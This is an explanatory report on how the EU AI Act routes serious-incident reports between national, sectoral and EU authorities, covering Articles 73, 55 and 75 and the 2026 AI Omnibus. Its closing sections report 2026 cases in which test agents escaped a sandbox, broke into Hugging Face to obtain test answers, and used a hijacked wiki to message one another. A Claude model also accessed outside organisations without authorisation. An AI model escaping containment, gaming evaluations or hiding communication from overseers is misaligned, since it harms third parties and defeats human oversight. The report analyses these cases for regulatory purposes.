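# How the EU AI Act divides serious incident reporting between national, sectoral and EU authorities

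## What is a serious incident, and who normally receives the report?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires the companies behind certain AI systems to tell a public authority when those systems cause serious harm. These reports go by default to a national regulator in the country where the incident occurred. If a company already has to report under other EU law, as makers of medical devices and many financial firms do, it must report only fundamental-rights breaches under the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives reports on the most capable general-purpose models and, under a July 2026 amendment, on some AI systems.

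The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine banned practices at the top of the scale and describes most systems as posing limited or no risk. High-risk systems fall between these levels, and the normal reporting duty, in Article 73, applies only to them. A system can be high-risk because it is put to a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, judging creditworthiness or examining asylum claims. It can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys, or serves as a safety component in one. Article 73 does not require a report on an AI system outside both annexes, however serious the harm.

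The provider must report a serious incident. The provider is the company or body that develops the system and places it on the market under its own name, while the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. If an employer buys recruitment software from a technology firm, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Because the deployer is the one using the system, the provider will often learn of the harm second-hand.

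### The four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is a serious incident if it results, directly or indirectly, in one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
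- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition of a serious incident covers only events in which harm has happened, so it excludes near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose reporting framework the Commission wants to match where it can, distinguishes an "AI incident", which causes harm, from an "AI hazard", which could have caused harm but did not. Under that distinction, a near miss is an AI hazard.

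The word "serious" appears in (a), (b) and (d) but not in (c). On a literal reading, any breach of a rule that protects fundamental rights is therefore a serious incident, even if a system unlawfully rejected only one job applicant. The Commission reads the definition more narrowly.

### How the Commission reads the definition

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but it missed that date. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. A final version was to follow in time for 2 August 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025).

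No final version of the guidance appears to exist as of early December 2026. The European Commission still listed it as under preparation when it proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, was still pointing firms to the draft in August 2026. The Commission's consultation questionnaire, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, states that it is a working document and does not prejudge the final decision. The draft guidance is good evidence of how the Commission thinks, but it is not legally binding.

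The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines an incident or malfunction very broadly, including misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Because almost any fault qualifies, whether it counts as a serious incident depends mainly on whether it caused the harm and whether the harm was severe enough.

The causation test is counterfactual. A fault caused the harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. A human decision between the fault and the harm does not break the chain, which is what "indirectly" adds. The Commission's examples all have this shape:

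- A system misreads a medical image, the physician relies on the reading, and the wrong diagnosis or treatment harms the patient.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable, and the lender refuses the loan.
- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer looks only at those who passed.

The Commission would count only harm from using a system for its intended purpose or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It would leave out harm due to users' unexpected errors. This distinction will be hard to apply in practice because some errors, such as a doctor trusting a tool too much, are fairly predictable.

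The severity threshold depends on the kind of harm. It is fairly low for health, where a temporary impairment of a body function or a condition that puts someone in hospital can be enough. It is high for critical infrastructure, where the disruption must also be irreversible. The Commission's indications of irreversibility include physical infrastructure that needs rebuilding, essential records that nobody can reliably restore, and a disabled power substation that would take years to replace. A power cut that engineers repair overnight would presumably not qualify, though a death during it could still make it reportable under (a). Property damage is serious when the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For environmental harm, the Commission borrows from EU environmental crime law and considers how long the damage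 lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible.

Fundamental-rights incidents get the most creative reading. The Commission concedes that the word "serious" is missing from (c), but argues that Article 73 concerns serious incidents only and that (c) must therefore be narrow. Reportable breaches are those that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", the Charter being the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Otherwise, the Commission reasons, authorities would receive a flow of reports that call for no action. It gives three examples of breaches that pass:

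- a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender;
- a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region, or who live in certain neighbourhoods;
- a biometric identification system that frequently misidentifies people of a different ethnic background.

Each of these is a pattern in how a system treats a group. In the causation example, a faulty credit score led to a borrower being refused a loan, but one refusal is not a large-scale interference, so it would be reportable only as part of a pattern. A provider that waits for individual complaints may never see the pattern, because rejected applicants do not know about the other rejections.

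The legal argument for this threshold is weaker than the practical one. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident", so it is odd to narrow that definition by arguing that incidents must be serious. The OECD definition of a serious incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, also weakens the draft's argument. It expressly requires a "serious violation of human rights" or a serious breach of the law protecting rights, but EU lawmakers did not include the word "serious" in point (c). In the consultation, the Commission asked for examples above and below the threshold, which suggests that it had not settled where the threshold lies.

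### From the incident to the report

Under Article 73, the provider reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred, regardless of where the provider is based. This authority is the national body that the state designates to enforce the Act's rules on AI systems. In some fields it is an existing regulator, such as the financial supervisor for a bank's credit scoring. A Dutch company whose recruitment system discriminates in Spain reports in Spain, and if the same incident also occurred in Portugal, it reports there too. If the provider does not know the exact location, the European Commission proposes using the deployer's place of business. The July 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 73, as a law firm's marked-up text of the Act shows (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

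The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. There is also a final deadline, which runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident, and it applies even if the cause is still being investigated.

| What happened | Latest date for the report |
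|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |

After a death, a suspected causal link to the AI system is enough to trigger the duty to report. The 15 days are a maximum, because the timing of the report must reflect how severe the incident is.

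"Widespread infringement", a term from EU consumer law, means conduct that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests across borders. One form is an operator engaging in the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. The Commission adds in the draft guidance that the two-day limit applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident. A recruitment system that screens out women in France, Italy and Poland at the same time could meet both conditions, and its provider would then have two days to report instead of 15.

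Two days is little time to understand a failure, so Article 73(5) lets the provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. The Commission recommends doing this when a power or water system has failed and it is not yet clear whether the damage is irreversible.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must also immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. The Commission considers a provider unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours.

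After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also preserve the evidence and inform the authorities before making any change to the system that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such changes include software updates to the components involved, overwritten training data and modified log files. This requirement will sometimes conflict with the duty to correct, because an update may be the quickest way to stop a faulty system from doing more harm but may also destroy evidence of what went wrong. Article 73 resolves the conflict by requiring the provider to notify the authorities before the change, but not to get their permission.

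The authority has seven days from receiving the notification to take appropriate measures under Article 19 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, the general law on unsafe products. These measures can go as far as withdrawing the product from the market or recalling it. In a fast-moving case, the authority may have to choose a measure based on an incomplete first report, early in the provider's investigation.

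When a market surveillance authority receives a report of a fundamental-rights incident, it must inform the national bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law. National authorities must also immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The Commission is therefore the one body that should learn of all the incidents reported to national authorities, though only through those authorities. It is unclear what the Commission then does for authorities in other countries, because the draft guidance covers its role only in a one-line note about informing other authorities and an "alert system".

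### When the duty starts

Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the core duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

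It is not obvious whether incident reporting was delayed along with the postponed high-risk duties. Those duties are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while incident reporting is in Article 73, in Chapter IX. The amended Article 113, which sets the start dates, postpones only the sections of Chapter III, and whatever it does not list applies from 2 August 2026. For products, the amendment even seems to bring reporting forward. The old Article 113 delayed the high-risk classification of products "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" until August 2027. Lawmakers removed that phrase, which was broad enough to include reporting.

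Published timetables therefore give different start dates for the reporting duty. Digital Policy Alert's regulatory database entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus*, gives 2 August 2026 and treats this as a date brought forward for products. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online copy of the Act, gives the same date. Latvijas Banka tells firms that the duty applies from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

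The first answer is right about the wording of Article 113, and the second is very probably right about what providers have to do. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1 of Chapter III. Until Article 6 applies, Article 73 is in force but there are no high-risk systems for providers to report on.

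Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion. If a high-risk AI system was on the market before the new Chapter III dates, the Act applies to its provider and deployer only once the system's design changes significantly after those dates. A recruitment system on sale today therefore falls outside Article 73 for two separate reasons. The timing of the deployer's duty to pass on news of an incident is clearer, because Article 26, which imposes it, is in the postponed part of the Act.

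Lawmakers also seem to have assumed that reporting would start with the other high-risk duties. The AI Omnibus requires the Commission to add equivalents of several of the Act's duties, including Article 73, to the separate machinery law by 2 August 2028, and the European Union gives alignment with the start of the high-risk rules as a reason. However, the amended Act does not explicitly delay Article 73 until those rules start. A sentence on this in the final guidance would remove the doubt.

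Under Article 111(2), systems already on the market by December 2027 stay outside the reporting duty unless their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In the first years, national authorities will mostly receive reports about new and redesigned systems, while much of the AI that employers, schools and lenders use may be older.

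## When do medical, financial and other sectoral rules narrow the AI Act report?

Sectoral law can change an Article 73 report in two ways. Article 74 can direct the report to a specialised regulator, such as a financial supervisor, and Article 73(9) and (10) can limit the provider's reporting duty to fundamental-rights incidents. Either change can apply without the other. For example, if the AI that controls a lift's doors fails and injures a passenger, the manufacturer reports to the authority responsible for lift safety, but it must still report the injury because nothing in Article 73 narrows the duty for lifts.

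### Which regulator receives the report

Providers of hiring or exam-scoring software will usually report to whichever general AI authority the member state has designated. The amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, names a different recipient in several fields:

- For products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, it is the authority that already does market surveillance for that product.
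- For AI systems that financial institutions sell or use in providing financial services, it is the national financial supervisor.
- For policing, migration, border control, justice and elections, it is the data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions.
- For systems that EU institutions use, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

Member states may choose another authority for products and for finance if they ensure coordination with the usual regulator. A provider therefore has to check each country's designations to find out which authority receives its report.

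The financial rule covers only AI with a direct connection to financial services. A bank's credit-scoring system qualifies, but its software for sorting job applications probably does not, so one bank may deal with two authorities. It is also unclear which firms count as financial institutions. In comments on the AI Omnibus that the Council of the European Union collected in early 2026, Ireland asked for a definition, perhaps as a list of laws, but the final regulation did not add one.

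None of this reduces what the provider must report. Suppose police use software to help assess the danger to a victim of domestic violence. The software rates the danger as low, and the victim's partner then kills them. If a fault in the software contributed to the death, the provider must report the death itself, even though the report may go to a data protection authority.

### A medical device that misses strokes

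Article 73(10) automatically narrows the reporting duty for AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, under the EU's two device regulations. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers devices in general, and the IVDR covers laboratory tests on samples such as blood.

Suppose software for reading brain scans misses a stroke and the patient dies. The manufacturer reports the death to the national device authority under the MDR's incident-reporting system, known as vigilance, rather than under the AI Act.

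Now suppose the manufacturer discovers that the software misses strokes far more often in patients from one ethnic group. That may be a fundamental-rights incident, because EU law prohibits racial discrimination in healthcare. If it is, the manufacturer must also report it under the AI Act, to the authority the member state has chosen. That authority may not be the device authority, so the manufacturer could have to report the same flaw to two regulators.

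It is hard to say when a less accurate device crosses that line. The discrimination rules apply most obviously to the hospital that treats the patient, and they allow some unequal effects if these are sufficiently justified. The European Commission's draft guidance has only an ellipsis in brackets where a medical example would go, and the Commission used its consultation questionnaire to ask respondents for examples.

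The narrowing leaves little unreported, at least for deaths and injuries. The device rules go further than the AI Act because they cover faults that might have caused serious harm as well as those that did. They also count user errors that stem from a device's ergonomic design. Their deadlines are the same two, ten and 15 days, though the events that trigger them differ slightly. The Commission took much of its reading of "serious harm to health" from guidance on medical devices.

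### A bank that rejects whole neighbourhoods

Article 73(9) applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, but only if the provider is subject to other EU law with "equivalent" reporting duties.

The European Commission gives the example of a lending model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. If a bank built this model for its own use, the bank would be the provider. Banks already have to report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT risk in finance. The Commission treats DORA's reporting rules as equivalent to the AI Act's for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance, so the bank would report only fundamental-rights incidents under the AI Act.

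The narrowing does not affect this case, because systematic discrimination is a fundamental-rights incident. The same is true of the Commission's other financial example, an insurance tool that infers hereditary conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises premiums without consent.

The narrowing may remove any duty to report other kinds of harm. For example, a faulty pricing tool might quote a patient a health insurance premium far above the correct one, leading the patient to go without cover, delay treatment and become seriously ill. This could be a serious incident, because the definition includes indirect harm to health. If DORA counts as equivalent, the insurer would not have to report the incident under the AI Act. It probably would not have to report it under DORA either, because its IT systems were running normally.

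The outcome also depends on who built the system. If the bank buys its scoring model from a software company, that company is the provider, and DORA's duty to report incidents falls on financial firms, not on their suppliers. The software company would therefore have to report all four kinds of harm under the wording of Article 73(9). It would normally report to the bank's financial supervisor, because Article 74 also covers systems that financial institutions use but did not build. The draft guidance does not make this distinction. It refers to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", which makes little sense because a financial entity is a firm.

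### Does "equivalent" cover harm from a wrong decision?

The AI Act does not list the laws that count as equivalent. Besides DORA, the draft guidance names the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), which covers physical and other threats to essential services. The table compares these laws with the device rules, which narrow the report without any test of equivalence. The draft omits the deadlines for DORA and for devices. The DORA deadlines are in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301, and the device deadlines are in Article 87 of the MDR and Article 82 of the IVDR.

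| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDR and IVDR | Device manufacturer | A device problem that led, or might have led, to death, serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat | National device authority | 2 days for a serious public health threat; 10 days for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 15 days otherwise |
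| DORA | Bank, insurer or other financial firm | A major incident that compromises the security of IT systems | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after awareness; update within 72 hours of the first report; final report within a month of the update |
| NIS2 | "Essential" or "important" entity | A significant incident that compromises data or IT services | National cyber incident response team or competent authority | Early warning within 24 hours; notification within 72 hours; final report a month after the notification |
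| CER | Entity that the state has identified as critical | An event that significantly disrupts an essential service, or could do so | Competent authority | 24 hours; detailed report within a month where relevant |

DORA and NIS2 concern the security and availability of IT systems. The NIS2 definition of an incident, which the European Commission quotes in a footnote, requires an event that compromises the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. An AI system can make a harmful decision without any such event, because it can produce a wrong answer while it is online, secure and working with correct data.

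CER is broader because its trigger is not limited to IT, but it still requires actual or potential disruption. Suppose an AI system that controls traffic lights gives two streams of traffic a green light at once, and a driver dies in the collision. Traffic is flowing again within an hour. The death is clearly a serious incident under the AI Act, but it may not count as a significant disruption of the road network. If the narrower reporting duty applies to the provider, it might not have to report the death to anyone under these laws.

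In its questionnaire, the European Commission describes the postcode and pharmacy cases as incidents that require a report under DORA. It is hard to see why, since neither involves a compromised IT system.

There is a reasonable case for the Commission's approach. Sectoral reporting duties can be "equivalent" without being identical, and Article 73(9) is meant to spare companies from reporting the same event twice. Lawmakers also kept the duty to report fundamental-rights incidents, presumably because sectoral laws tend to miss them. But that choice suggests they expected sectoral laws to cover the other three kinds of harm. The medical device rules largely cover harm to health, while DORA and NIS2 cover harm only when it comes with an IT security incident.

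The Commission does not seem to regard the matter as settled, since it asked respondents whether reporting under CER, DORA, NIS2 and two other laws is "always", "sometimes" or "never" equivalent. "Sometimes" would give the most sensible result, with a provider skipping the AI Act report only when another law required it to report the same event. But Article 73(9) does not fit that answer well, because it depends on which laws the provider is subject to, not on whether those laws cover the particular incident.

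That wording also makes it risky to add more laws to the list. The other two in the questionnaire are the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. Almost every provider of an Annex III system processes personal data and is therefore subject to the GDPR. If the GDPR's duty to report data breaches counted as equivalent, the exception would apply to most of the cases the rule covers. The draft guidance leaves the overlap with both laws for later.

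Law firms have presented the draft as clearer than it is. Taylor Wessing (2025) welcomed "much-needed clarity" and listed DORA, NIS2, CER and the MDR together as equivalent regimes. Latham & Watkins also described NIS2 as an existing, equivalent regime. A company that relies on these summaries could stop reporting deaths and injuries because of a draft that is not binding.

### Power grids and water supply

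The draft guidance is least convincing on critical infrastructure. The European Commission reasons that CER and NIS2 already cover the relevant sectors, including electricity, water and road traffic, so incidents involving AI safety components in those sectors need to be reported under the AI Act only when they infringe fundamental rights. One of its examples is a system that decides where to cut power during shortages and repeatedly chooses low-income areas.

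As with the bank, whether Article 73(9) applies depends on who the provider is. A utility that buys a control system from a technology company is the deployer, and the technology company is the provider. The utility has to report under CER or NIS2, but the provider may not have to. If it doesn't, Article 73(9) does not narrow its duty to report under the AI Act.

Under the Commission's reading, the Act's two-day deadline for disruption of critical infrastructure would also rarely apply, because providers of the AI systems that help run power, water and road networks would not have to report such disruption. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission expects a provider to treat a customer's NIS2 incident as a serious incident under the AI Act if the AI caused it and the disruption is irreversible. The two passages are easiest to reconcile if the narrowing covers utilities that build their own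 AI but not independent suppliers.

The draft also wrongly suggests that banks and digital infrastructure may have to report incidents under CER. Article 8 of that directive exempts both from its incident-reporting duty. Banks do not normally report under NIS2 either, because DORA applies instead, so the question for them is whether DORA's reporting obligations are equivalent to the AI Act's.

### Products with no exception, and the special case of machinery

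The AI Act narrows reporting duties for medical devices but not for other products in Section A of Annex I. Makers of AI safety components for toys, lifts or pressure equipment, for example, must report all four kinds of serious incident under the Act. The European Commission accepts that they may have to report the same incident again under product law. The two reports will often go to the same authority.

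In its questionnaire, the Commission asked whether reporting duties in these product laws are equivalent to the AI Act's and so reduce the AI Act report. But Article 73(9) covers only systems in Annex III, so guidance could not extend it to lifts or toys. Article 2(13) gives the Commission a new power to limit AI Act duties that overlap with product law, but according to the official text on EUR-Lex, that power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, not Article 73. Removing the double report would therefore require another change in the law.

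The AI Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also contains the laws on cars, aircraft, ships and trains. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in Section B, and Article 73 is not one of them. If the AI safety system on a factory robot fails and the robot crushes a worker's hand, the manufacturer will not have to report the incident under the AI Act. The draft guidance is out of date on this point, as it still gives machinery as an example of a product subject to Article 73.

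A replacement duty is supposed to come through machinery law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide that reproduces the amendments, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. The new duty is not yet in place, and there will be a gap if the Commission misses its August 2028 deadline.

It is also unclear what the new duty will look like. The Commission must put it in an annex that mostly concerns how manufacturers design and build machines, whereas companies report incidents after a sale. Because the annex deals with health and safety, the new duty may not cover fundamental-rights incidents.

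### Medical devices could be next

The medical device industry wanted similar treatment in the AI Omnibus. MedTech Europe, its trade association, reports that the European Parliament supported moving the AI requirements into sectoral law, but the Council, which represents member states, insisted on keeping both sets of rules. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, welcomed the change for machinery in its statement *AI omnibus* (2026) but complained that medical devices had been "left out".

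The issue is now part of a separate revision of the device regulations. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). The Parliament's health committee adopted a position in early December 2026 that largely kept the Commission's overall proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote on the revision in December. The Council must also agree before the revision becomes law.

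If devices move to Section B, Article 73(10) will no longer apply to them. The manufacturer of the stroke software would still report the patient's death under the device rules. But it would no longer have to report the software's failures in one ethnic group as a fundamental-rights incident, unless lawmakers added an equivalent duty to those rules.

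## When does the report go to the EU AI Office instead?

Reports go to the AI Office under two provisions. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents there. Under Article 75(1a), which the AI Omnibus added, providers of some high-risk AI systems also report there, mainly those that also developed the underlying model. Article 75(1a) has little effect yet because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so all the test cases of 2026 concern Article 55.

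### Reports on the most capable models

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and companies build AI systems on it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of such a model to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days and does not explain when a report to national authorities is appropriate. The European Commission's draft guidance does not cover Article 55 reports.

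The detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out its deadlines, which mostly match those in Article 73:

| What happened | First report under the Code | Article 73 deadline |
|---|---|---|
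| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights | 5 days | No such category |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a fundamental-rights incident | 15 days | 15 days |

The important difference is that the Code covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four kinds of harm listed in Article 3(49). Thieves who copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may not have hurt anyone yet. A company that has signed the Code has promised to report the theft within five days, but it is less clear that the Act requires a report.

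The first report covers:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved, and the evidence that it was involved;
- what the provider has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

If the provider does not know something yet, it can say so. It then sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The complete account also includes an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn about near misses only as background to a serious incident.

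In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The template lacks a field that act legal would have expected, showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

### Reports on systems built by the model's developer

Article 75(1), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, makes the AI Office exclusively responsible for supervising an AI system if the same company, or the same corporate group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The model does not need to have systemic risk. If the system is high-risk, Article 75(1a) sends its serious incident reports to the AI Office too. There are four exceptions, for which the report still goes to a national authority:

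- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts;
- systems for critical infrastructure, listed in point 2 of Annex III;
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions themselves provide, in the last case only for financial services;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The third exception covers systems "provided by" the authorities, although CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes it as covering systems "used for law enforcement". If a model developer sells police the software that rates the danger to victims of domestic violence, the police use the system but do not provide it. The developer therefore reports a death to the AI Office and not to a data protection authority. Likewise, if a bank buys its credit-scoring system from the company that built the underlying model,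 that company reports to the AI Office instead of the bank's financial supervisor.

The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who developed the model. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A LinkedIn tool that filters job applications could be covered. As the text is laid out, the four exceptions do not apply to these systems.

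### A hiring tool from a model developer

Suppose an American company develops a general-purpose model and sells a hiring tool built on it. The company's EU legal representative is in Ireland. An employer in Spain uses the tool, which turns out to reject older applicants systematically.

The company reports to the AI Office. It must normally do so within 15 days, because Article 75(1a) carries over the deadlines from Article 73. The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is located, in this case Ireland.

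A Dutch firm that licensed the same model for an identical tool would instead report under Article 73 in Spain, where the incident occurred, because it did not develop the model. If the model has systemic risk and contributed to the discrimination, its American developer may also have to report the incident to the AI Office under Article 55.

The location rule is odd because the applicants are in Spain in both cases, yet Article 75(1a) does not require the AI Office to tell the Spanish authority when the American company sells the tool. Spain may still find out from the employer, if the employer notices the discrimination. Deployers have their own duty to inform the authorities, and the AI Office's exclusive responsibility does not extend to a deployer that is independent of the provider.

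It is also unclear who informs the bodies that enforce equality law. Article 75(1a) applies Article 73's duty to inform them "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), which presumably means that the AI Office informs them. The article does not specify whether these are the bodies in Ireland or in Spain.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently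 without being instructed to. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the incident.

Anthropic then disclosed something similar. During testing, one of its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Two other OpenAI incidents took place in the spring, before the Hugging Face intrusion, but became public only in September. In one, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. In the other, according to independent researchers, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

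A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026)). News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the hijacking of a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relies on Reuters, says it did and attributes the confirmation to Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the wiki hijacking.

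Regnier may have been talking about the Hugging Face report. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Regnier confirming "an incident report from OpenAI" when asked about the wiki, which could refer to either incident. Euractiv's version is later and treats the incidents separately, so it is probably more reliable, but the question is still open. If OpenAI did report the wiki, it is not known when, and Regnier declined to give a date. Whether the company reported "without undue delay" depends on that date.

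### From voluntary answers to formal requests

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide by early September. On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

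Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, had told MLex a few days earlier that the AI Office could not restrict models and that its strongest power was to impose fines. Article 93 of the Act supports Regnier, since it lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But Scannell has a point about enforcement, because the penalty for refusing is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

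OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). News of the requests broke on 9 October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

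In early December, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had not opened formal proceedings by then, although some coverage calls this an investigation. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

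### Did OpenAI have to report?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required any of these reports. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be (Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*). Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argues that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules because it happened during testing (Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*).

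Küsters relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". This argument is strong for the unreleased model. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so it is doubtful that OpenAI was legally the provider of a model it had never released.

GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, had already been released and was available in Europe, and its provider has a duty to report serious incidents, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release, so it does not cover further tests on a model already on the market. OpenAI had switched off the usual safety filters for the test, but those filters are separate from the model, and removing them does not obviously create a new, unreleased one.

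This is the best argument that OpenAI was required to report, but OpenAI attributes the intrusion chiefly to the unreleased model, so GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it may have been small. The argument would not apply to an escape that involved only unreleased models. Developers usually test their most capable models before release, so it would miss some of the incidents that regulators would most want to hear about.

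Article 3(49) also defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, whereas Article 55 applies to providers of *models*. The sensible reading is that providers must report incidents in systems that run on their models. An agent is such a system, because it combines a model with software that lets the model act, so this mismatch in wording should not have excused OpenAI from reporting. The mismatch matters more for stolen weights, because weights can be stolen without any system malfunctioning.

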